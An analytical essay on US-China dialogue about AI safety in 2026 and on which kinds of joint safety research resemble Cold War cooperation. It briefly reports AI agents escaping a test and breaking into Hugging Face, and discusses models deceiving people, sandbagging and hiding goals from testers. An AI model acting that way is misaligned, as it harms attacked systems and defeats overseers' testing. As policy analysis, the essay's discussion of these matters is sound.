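The texts are otherwise so close that officials must have negotiated common wording. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese text doesn't use it, and neither does the brief English report in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The difference in wording matters little for the title of a meeting, but a channel for reporting incidents needs an agreed definition of what it covers.

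Neither text mentions joint research, testing or access to models. The American and Soviet space agencies, by contrast, had agreed on how to run a joint flight before their leaders announced it.

Analysts nevertheless thought the summit had been useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which quotes Wang, adds that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

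### The incident channel

Some commentators have compared the channel for AI incidents to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents were serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

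An incident in July 2026 shows why the definition is difficult. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Any government whose companies build similar systems might want to know that the agents had escaped the limits of their test. But the target was American, and a full report to Beijing could have revealed what an unreleased model could do and how its safeguards had failed. An American official could not tell from the published texts whether to send an alert.

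The most detailed public plan for the channel comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted its article, which cites a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. This person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specific problems in November. The article suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide:

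- which incidents each side must report
- how quickly it must report them
- what information it must share
- what happens if it fails to report.

The last item would be the hardest to enforce. A government that reports an accident admits a failure, and it may be able to keep the accident secret, as the Soviet Union did with the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk. A reporting duty is more credible if outsiders have some chance of discovering an incident themselves. They might notice an attack on a public network, but a model's misbehavior on a company's own computers would be much easier to hide.

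### Shenzhen and the missing November round

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

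Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific countries. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Back in Washington, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026).

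Bessent described the result differently, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations and that humans should always be involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

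The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), says less. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate more, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but it does not mention military AI, guardrails or joint rules. It also reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "superintelligence", while Xi used the ordinary Chinese term for AI. The two leaders agreed to prepare an action plan for their wider relationship, but the account does not say whether the plan will include AI.

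Both governments publicly support human control of AI, but only the American side has described a military commitment. The commitment Bessent described covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is vaguer. A commander could approve a list of targets that an AI system had chosen and claim that a human had been involved.

The November round of the dialogue may not have taken place. In October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced a session or a result by early December. Officials may have met privately, or they may be counting the leaders' own conversation as the round. But that conversation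 lasted only an hour and also covered trade, energy and Taiwan (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so it could hardly have settled the rules for an incident channel.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at a summit in Miami.

### Chips, copying and a spy scandal

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips.

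He also argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, slowing Chinese AI development is a safety measure. Washington defends the controls on safety grounds, but China has objected to them since they were first announced, and they are among its main grievances.

The two countries also disagree about distillation, in which a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without anyone stealing the underlying code.

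On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

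Developers everywhere use distillation, which is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Accounts differ on how much the practice has helped China. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

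The dispute makes joint testing harder. Testers have to ask a model many questions and study the answers to find its weaknesses, and a developer could use the same answers for distillation. An American company that fears copying therefore has a reason to refuse the access a Chinese safety laboratory would need.

The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 went ahead despite strains between the two countries. This is only weak evidence that the AI talks are well insulated, because both leaders also wanted to protect the trade truce.

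### What the scientists have done

Researchers began meeting before the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings, started in England in October 2023. Its conveners were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley), and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin (both at Tsinghua University in Beijing). The series is not strictly American–Chinese, because some of its best-known Western members live in neither country.

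In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed several "red lines" for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its developers. In Venice that September, participants called for national safety authorities to work together on incident reporting. Two years later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. The scientists may have influenced them, but governments already had hotlines for other dangers and could have thought of the idea themselves. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 discussed evidence that advanced models sometimes deceive people, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

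The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more technical. More than 100 people, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore that April and divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Singapore offered both sides a neutral place to meet, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna did for fusion. But the Singapore document lists research that others might take up, whereas INTOR's specialists went home with calculations to do.

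Scientists from the two countries have also written papers together. Yao and Zhang joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a policy article in *Science* that reports no joint experiment. It argues that companies and governments should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, was written mainly at Peking University, with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California. Researchers at American and Chinese universities publish other technical papers together without a government programme.

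That university work is the only substantial joint research so far. The official meetings and expert dialogues have produced principles, lists and personal contacts. No team from either country is publicly known to have tested an unreleased model from the other at the developer's invitation, as British scientists tested the Soviet T-3 tokamak. The United States helped launch a network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members have run tests together, but China does not belong to it.

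Americans can examine some Chinese models without an invitation because Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In September 2025 an American government centre published tests of several DeepSeek models. It found that they were easier to trick into following malicious instructions than American models were. Chinese researchers can question American models only through companies' services, which the strongest American companies do not offer in China.

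### Proposals for the next step

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, promotes an approach it calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would strengthen safety at home for its own reasons, and the two would exchange useful lessons without waiting for a treaty. This would suit governments that distrust each other, because a safeguard on an American model protects people whether or not China adopts it. The United States fitted locks to its nuclear weapons for the same reason. Parallel work helps less if companies cut back on safety for fear of falling behind, because they would then need some assurance that their rivals were being equally careful.

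Scholars at the Brookings Institution have put more emphasis on official talks about a few specific problems. Webster and Hass, in *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* (2024), recommended discussing military uses, protecting useful cooperation and avoiding questions the governments could not resolve. Brookings has also run a Track 2 dialogue with Tsinghua University since 2019, which produced a joint glossary of AI terms. The dispute over "SI" and "AI" suggests that this modest work was worth doing. Brookings held a panel on the subject in October 2026, which the state-run China Daily covered favourably in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

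Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the next round to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's plan to compare testing methods, so it may be the easiest subject to begin with. Each side could explain how it tests for a danger without handing over a model, though others might learn how to develop dangerous abilities from a detailed test for them.

Yuyuan Tantian would bring more countries into the discussion, but Trump is unlikely to accept that. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could build trust with China first, since Washington might move slowly. California has its own frontier AI law and many of the leading AI companies,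 but it cannot lift federal export controls or speak for the American armed forces.

Opponents of engagement fear that China would use it to learn about American models while ignoring any promises it made. They have a recent grievance in the distillation dispute and a precedent in the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it. These objections are stronger against shared access to models or a promise to slow development than against an incident channel, which requires neither.

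Some American politicians would go much further than refusing access to models. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban Americans from AI research with Chinese organisations. The bill makes no general exception for safety, so it could end even the university work. Even without such a law, Congress could use a spending clause, like the one that restricts NASA's work with China, to stop American agencies from joining any projects Trump and Xi agree on.

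## How far frontier AI safety research resembles the Cold War cases

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI but have not chosen a joint research project. The choice matters because AI safety research includes very different kinds of work, some with close Cold War parallels and some with none. Two countries can agree on a test procedure without revealing much, but explaining how to train a model to follow instructions could help a rival build a better product or weapon.

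### A threat both governments recognise

The US and Chinese governments both say that AI could harm them. In a 2021 paper on military AI, China warned that the technology could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit.

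*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race to build AI that outperforms people: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Loss of control is the clearest shared threat, because an AI that nobody could stop would endanger both countries, whichever one built it.

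In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries in 44 government and company documents aimed at domestic audiences. They read the documents in the original languages, labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, and graded how closely the two countries agreed. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong agreement on the need to tell users how a system works.

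That survey describes the situation in spring 2024. Much of its American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked when he returned to office, so the survey may overstate how much the current American government agrees with China.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave both governments a more concrete worry. Agents that can escape a test and attack an American company could attack a Chinese one, and a Chinese developer could lose control of its agents in the same way. Two months later the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, though the break-in may not have been the reason.

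But an American company's agents had attacked an American target, so Chinese officials could treat the incident as American carelessness. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country sees the other as the problem. Lonergan says Beijing also judges AI by what it could do to the Communist Party's hold on power, a danger Washington does not share.

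Smallpox is a weak comparison because hardly anyone wanted the virus to survive, whereas both governments want more capable AI, and the danger comes from those capabilities. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because both superpowers meant to keep them and both feared an accident.

### Whether sharing helps the rival compete

In its 2025 analysis, RAND warned that much AI safety technology is dual-use. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could also help a developer train a model to carry them out. Safer systems might also encourage riskier uses. If the United States helped make Chinese AI more controllable, China might put it into weapons or power grids while it was still unreliable.

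RAND accepts that China's researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. A lead that short was less likely to matter in fusion, where nobody expected a power station within months.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, are more optimistic. They write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They exclude sensitive intellectual property, which is a large exception because companies keep many of their best methods secret. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, take a middle position. They regard safety and capabilities as deeply intertwined, but point out that nuclear technology was no easier to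 separate and the superpowers still cooperated on parts of it.

The four conditions that the National Academies panel set in 1982 for restricting university research can help decide which AI research to restrict. Frontier AI meets three of them, since ideas reach products quickly, many have military uses, and a rival could soon benefit from them. The fourth is that the rival cannot get the technology elsewhere. A company's unpublished training method may meet this condition, but a published method that Chinese developers already use does not. By this standard, the United States would have good reason to protect some company secrets but little reason to restrict safety research that is already public.

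The United States may also have something to gain. RAND judged that the United States clearly led China in technical safety work, so an equal exchange of techniques would favour China. But American officials could learn from China's experience with incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations at the time required in some form. Each side also got something different from the 1958 exchange agreement.

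Beijing is suspicious too. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the September talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's rise. Both governments thus fear losing an advantage in the name of safety, the United States by giving it away and China by being forced to give it up.

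### Splitting the work

Apollo and Soyuz needed matching docking rings, but each side could keep almost everything else private. AI developers could divide some work similarly. They could agree on how to run a test and report the result, then each test their own models. The international network of safety institutes used British and Singaporean testing software in a pilot exercise, which shows that governments can share tools without pooling their models.

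AI agents, which act on other computer systems, may need an interface specification in a more literal sense. Bengio and colleagues call for ways to identify and authenticate agents so that people can trace what they do. If American and Chinese agents deal with each other online, a common identity format would help both sides and need not reveal how either side's agents work.

A shared specification for testing AI models would guarantee less than the Apollo–Soyuz docking drawings did. If the rings matched and the latches held, the ships were joined. But an AI model can pass every agreed test and still behave dangerously in use, and researchers do not yet know how to prevent this. Two countries could therefore divide up the testing and still not know whether either one's models were safe.

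### A neutral place to work

Singapore has come closest to providing one. It held a second scientific meeting in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting research agenda, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. A Chinese government think tank also took part, but no American government agency appears in the list of contributors.

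Other possible hosts are less neutral. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, while the American delegate told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes excludes China. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggests a compromise in which Chinese universities or individual researchers join as observers. That would bring in expertise without requiring the network's governments to admit the Chinese state.

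Some smaller countries could also act as intermediaries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that Britain and Germany collaborate closely with the United States but not with China, while several other European countries have strong research ties with both.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent of the World Health Organization. It argues that informal research networks have survived political hostility partly because they fill this gap, and that private foundations pay for much of their work. But a network that doesn't depend on Washington or Beijing has little influence over either government. Singapore can host a meeting and publish its results, but it has nothing like the smallpox programme's authority to reject a bad batch of vaccine.

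### Checking what the other side says

Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that can tell when it is being tested may understate its dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging) or hide goals that its developers would not want.

The British physicists in Moscow could trust measurements from a good instrument because electrons in a plasma scatter laser light the same way whether or not anyone is testing a claim. A tester who gets a reassuring answer from an AI model must also ask whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

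Claims about hardware are easier to check than claims about a model's behaviour. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so an inspector could in principle confirm how much computing power a site has. Brundage and Werner expect any American–Chinese commitments to rely on tracking computing power, and suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a template. Such tracking could help verify a promise to limit training, but inspectors would learn little from it about whether a finished model was safe.

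### Companies hold much of the knowledge

In the Cold War cases, the important experts mostly worked for governments or depended on government money. Private companies now develop most frontier AI, and they may refuse to share even when a government wants them to.

The treatment of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 shows how many people can block cooperation. In April the company announced that Mythos had found unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, it set up a project to give selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July the project had 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

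On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a version with more safeguards that the company had released three days earlier. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese tester would therefore have needed permission from both the company and the government, much as a Soviet scientist needed an invitation from an American laboratory and approval from the State Department.

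Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that no American or Chinese institution combines the ability to test models with authority over security and industry. MacCarthy and Schonander think this kind of split spoiled the 2024 talks in Geneva, where American technical experts met Chinese foreign policy officials. They want senior officials and technical specialists to attend together.

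Companies can also cooperate where governments hold back. In 2024 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, although China did not join the governments' statement. In China, however, it can be hard to tell private or academic views from official ones. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a loose coalition that includes bodies with direct government ties. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its creation a pivotal moment but expect domestic difficulties and geopolitical tension to constrain it.

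### Four risks of cooperation

The most systematic attempt to compare types of research is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four ways in which a joint project could do harm:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than one's own side.
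- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could let a hostile partner cause damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They assessed four areas for these risks and judged verification methods and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and model evaluations. They did not rate interpretability or training methods, which RAND covers. The last column of this table gives the closest Cold War match for each area.

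| Type of research | Bucknall and colleagues' judgement | Nearest Cold War case |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Less difficult | British measurement of the T-3 tokamak |
| Shared standards and test protocols | Less difficult | Apollo–Soyuz docking specification |
| Shared infrastructure | More difficult | ITER |
| Model evaluations | More difficult | Joint measurement of nuclear tests |
| Interpretability | Not rated | Open fusion research |
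| Training methods that make models obey | Not rated | No civilian case; weapon locks in part |

These judgements rest on reasoning, not on measurements of what leaked from past projects. Some of the people who made them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists and so has an interest in cooperation.

RAND was more cautious, suggesting that the United States might do best to avoid technical subjects and discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting. The two analyses agree about protocols but differ on verification, which is technical work that need not make anyone's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues' approach is more useful here, because a project should be judged by what it would reveal, and some technical projects would reveal very little.

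### Verification methods

Verification means checking a claim already made. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, a verifier tries to confirm or refute that. Without such a claim, an evaluator would have to find out what the data were, which could reveal much more than checking a claim would.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification relatively safe because of that limit. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector might similarly confirm how much computing power an AI developer used without seeing the model.

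The work still has risks. Designing a device to monitor chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and an inspector in a data centre could notice how its owner protects it. A partner could also hide a flaw in the method in order to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Working together would also give each government more reason to trust the tools, since its own experts would have helped to build them.

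The T-3 measurement is a good match for AI verification because it let sceptics confirm a rival's claim with their own instrument. But the British brought a method that already worked, while many proposed methods for verifying claims about AI are at an early stage. Artsimovich also wanted the visitors to get an accurate result. Tools for verifying an AI agreement would have to work even when a government had broken it and was trying to deceive the inspectors.

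### Shared standards and test protocols

A protocol sets out what people should do, such as how to test a model before release or when to report an accident. Writing one mostly means putting existing knowledge into an agreed form, so it need not advance AI or reveal a secret. A protocol can also let each country use its own methods, as the docking specification let each space agency build its own mechanism.

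Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would be a practical first step for Washington and Beijing, since their planned channel needs one. They could also agree on how to protect model weights from theft without describing their own defences. Countries have done something similar in cryptography, writing common security standards while keeping their own systems private.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging test methods for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and serious errors in critical infrastructure. This would be a form of the "AI safety in parallel" that the Carnegie Endowment promotes. Each government could ignore what the other shared, but the exchange could survive a disagreement because neither would be waiting for the other to act.

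The docking comparison fails on enforcement. American and Soviet engineers could test whether their seals and scale models fitted together, while a government may sign an AI test protocol and then apply it carelessly. Commercial interests also make agreement harder, because an AI standard could decide whose products sell, whereas the number of docking fingers hardly mattered. Bucknall and colleagues report that Chinese companies have benefited from international telecommunications standards they helped to push through, though they regard such misuse as the exception.

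### Model evaluations

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Joint work on them would let one country understand and build on the other's results. It would also help in testing models in several languages, which requires local knowledge.

To test a model well, testers often have to bring out its full ability. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their systems. Sharing such a technique may therefore help a rival improve its models as well as its tests. Tests for weapons knowledge can also reveal secrets or give a malicious developer a way to measure progress.

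The closest historical parallel is the 1988 nuclear test measurements, in which visitors learned the strength of an explosion without learning the design of the device. Knowing a bomb's yield did not help anyone build a bigger one, but the questions and answers in an AI evaluation can be used to train models. This is also why the dispute over distillation makes companies wary of outside testers.

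Governments could avoid much of this risk by choosing research topics carefully. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in testing models for false or biased answers, studying what makes a test reliable, and testing the systems that monitor a model. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both countries already worry about unreliable AI, so reliability testing has political support and carries less risk. It would be useful, but it would not address the weapons and cyberattacks that alarm officials most.

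### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to explain its behaviour. If they succeed, they may be able to detect a dangerous goal that a model conceals during tests. RAND warns that in a few cases interpretability discoveries have also inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have had fewer advanced chips because of American export controls.

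Fusion research is the closest comparison because it was basic science that everyone could learn from. Soviet physicists published the tokamak design, and richer laboratories abroad soon overtook them. American officials now have the opposite worry about AI, that a rival with less computing power would gain the most from shared ideas. The stakes are also higher, because a better way to build a model could reach customers quickly, while fusion electricity was decades away.

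Researchers in both countries can study the Chinese models whose weights are public, so a joint project would not need anyone's secret model. Its discoveries might help developers make better AI, but so might discoveries that scientists publish separately. Governments that already allow scientists to publish such work would therefore lose little by letting them collaborate, provided the project excluded companies' unpublished methods.

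### Training methods that make models obey

A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably do what a user asks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that score higher on those predictions. This training can make the model less likely to give harmful advice, but it also makes the model more useful.

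The method does not determine whose preferences the model will follow. RAND notes that a developer could use it to promote either freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A military could also use it to make a system follow orders more reliably.

Obedience is part of what makes an AI system worth using, so there may be no way to share the benefits of safety research without also making the recipient's systems more useful. None of the civilian Cold War projects had this problem. Smallpox vaccine protected people without making the recipient's army much stronger, and a docking ring did not improve a missile.

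Weapon locks partly resemble AI safety training, since they made weapons more useful to the armed forces, just as training makes models more useful. But a lock was a separate device, while training changes the model itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws a lesson for AI from Ding's finding that rivals need considerable trust to share complex safety technology.

The basic idea of training from human feedback is already public, so there is little left to protect. The valuable part is the practical experience of making it work on a frontier model, which is what a company would least want to share. A technique that stopped a system from copying or improving itself without permission might be an exception. Bucknall and colleagues think a country could share such a method if it reduced the danger to everyone and did not disclose commercial or military secrets.

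### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because AI has so many civilian uses. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but one that gives up advanced AI may also lose new medicines and economic growth.

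Their alternative relies on software costing almost nothing to copy. If the leading country shared its best model, the other would catch up at once, and neither could use AI to dominate. But each would suspect the other of hiding something better. They argue that a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most computing power would remove that suspicion, because both governments would know they already had the most advanced model. The laboratory would produce a version for each country, and the countries would split the computing power needed to run them about equally.

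The plan's weak point is that either government could use its researchers' knowledge from the joint laboratory in a secret project at home. That project would start with all the joint laboratory's findings and could add its own improvements. Goldstein and Salib would answer that no secret project could match the joint laboratory's resources. Each government could be confident of that only if it knew the other was not hiding large numbers of chips, so the plan depends on verification methods that do not yet work well.

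It would also be politically difficult, because the United States would have to share the computing power that its export controls are meant to keep from China. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an analyst's view that giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models even for defensive purposes is "politically radioactive". Advocates can reply that a race is more dangerous than sharing, because both sides will neglect safety to stay ahead, though a laboratory that had to remain the best in the world would still be racing against everyone outside it.

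### An ITER for AI

A less drastic idea is to share a large research facility and leave companies to develop their own products. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and mentions ITER as another possible comparison. He cautions that such a project could take many forms, including replacing private AI development or working alongside it.

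Bucknall and colleagues describe the more limited form, a shared group of computers for safety research. It would give scientists access to equipment they could not afford and could be used to test verification methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a similar step in a longer plan, in which the United States, China and others would invest in shared research infrastructure before a formal agreement takes effect.

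Computers are harder to confine to one purpose than a tokamak, because researchers with enough of them for large safety experiments could also train a more capable model. Each partner would find it easier to notice misuse on a shared system than in a secret laboratory, but sharing would not stop a partner from applying what it learned elsewhere.

A more practical objection is that a joint AI facility could take too long to build. Twenty-one years passed between the Geneva summit and the treaty to build ITER, and the reactor is still unfinished. An AI facility on that timetable would be obsolete before it opened. Governments could act faster by copying INTOR, the earlier fusion study, which did not need a shared site. But INTOR did not give any country a facility it could not have built alone.

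### An institute like IIASA

In 1972 Eastern and Western states founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. Its researchers study problems that cross borders, such as migration and biodiversity loss. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a similar institute for AI safety, with American and Chinese funding and researchers from around the world. As a weaker alternative, the two countries could each fund safety research at home and hold a joint conference every year.

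The obvious objection to cooperation is the risk of espionage. According to The National Interest, officials had the same fear about IIASA, but spying and theft never became major problems because the institute did no secret research. It argues that cooperation on AI safety could work the same way because scientists publish most AI safety research.

This reply is convincing for published research, but the most dangerous systems may be models that companies have not released, and an institute that avoided secrets could not examine them. IIASA is also a mixed precedent for insulating research from politics. The Reagan administration ended American government support for it in the early 1980s, and a private body, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, had to take over the country's membership.

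Models with public weights would be a more suitable subject for a new institute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so they are capable enough to be worth studying. Anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and developers cannot recall them after release. Researchers could look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that nobody could easily train it back in, and could test one another's methods on the same models.

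China might suspect that such an institute was meant to restrict its open models, which are central to its efforts to spread its technology abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore advise the United States to offer help making these models safer but not to press China to stop publishing them. The US government has also encouraged American companies to publish models, so the safety work would be useful to both countries.
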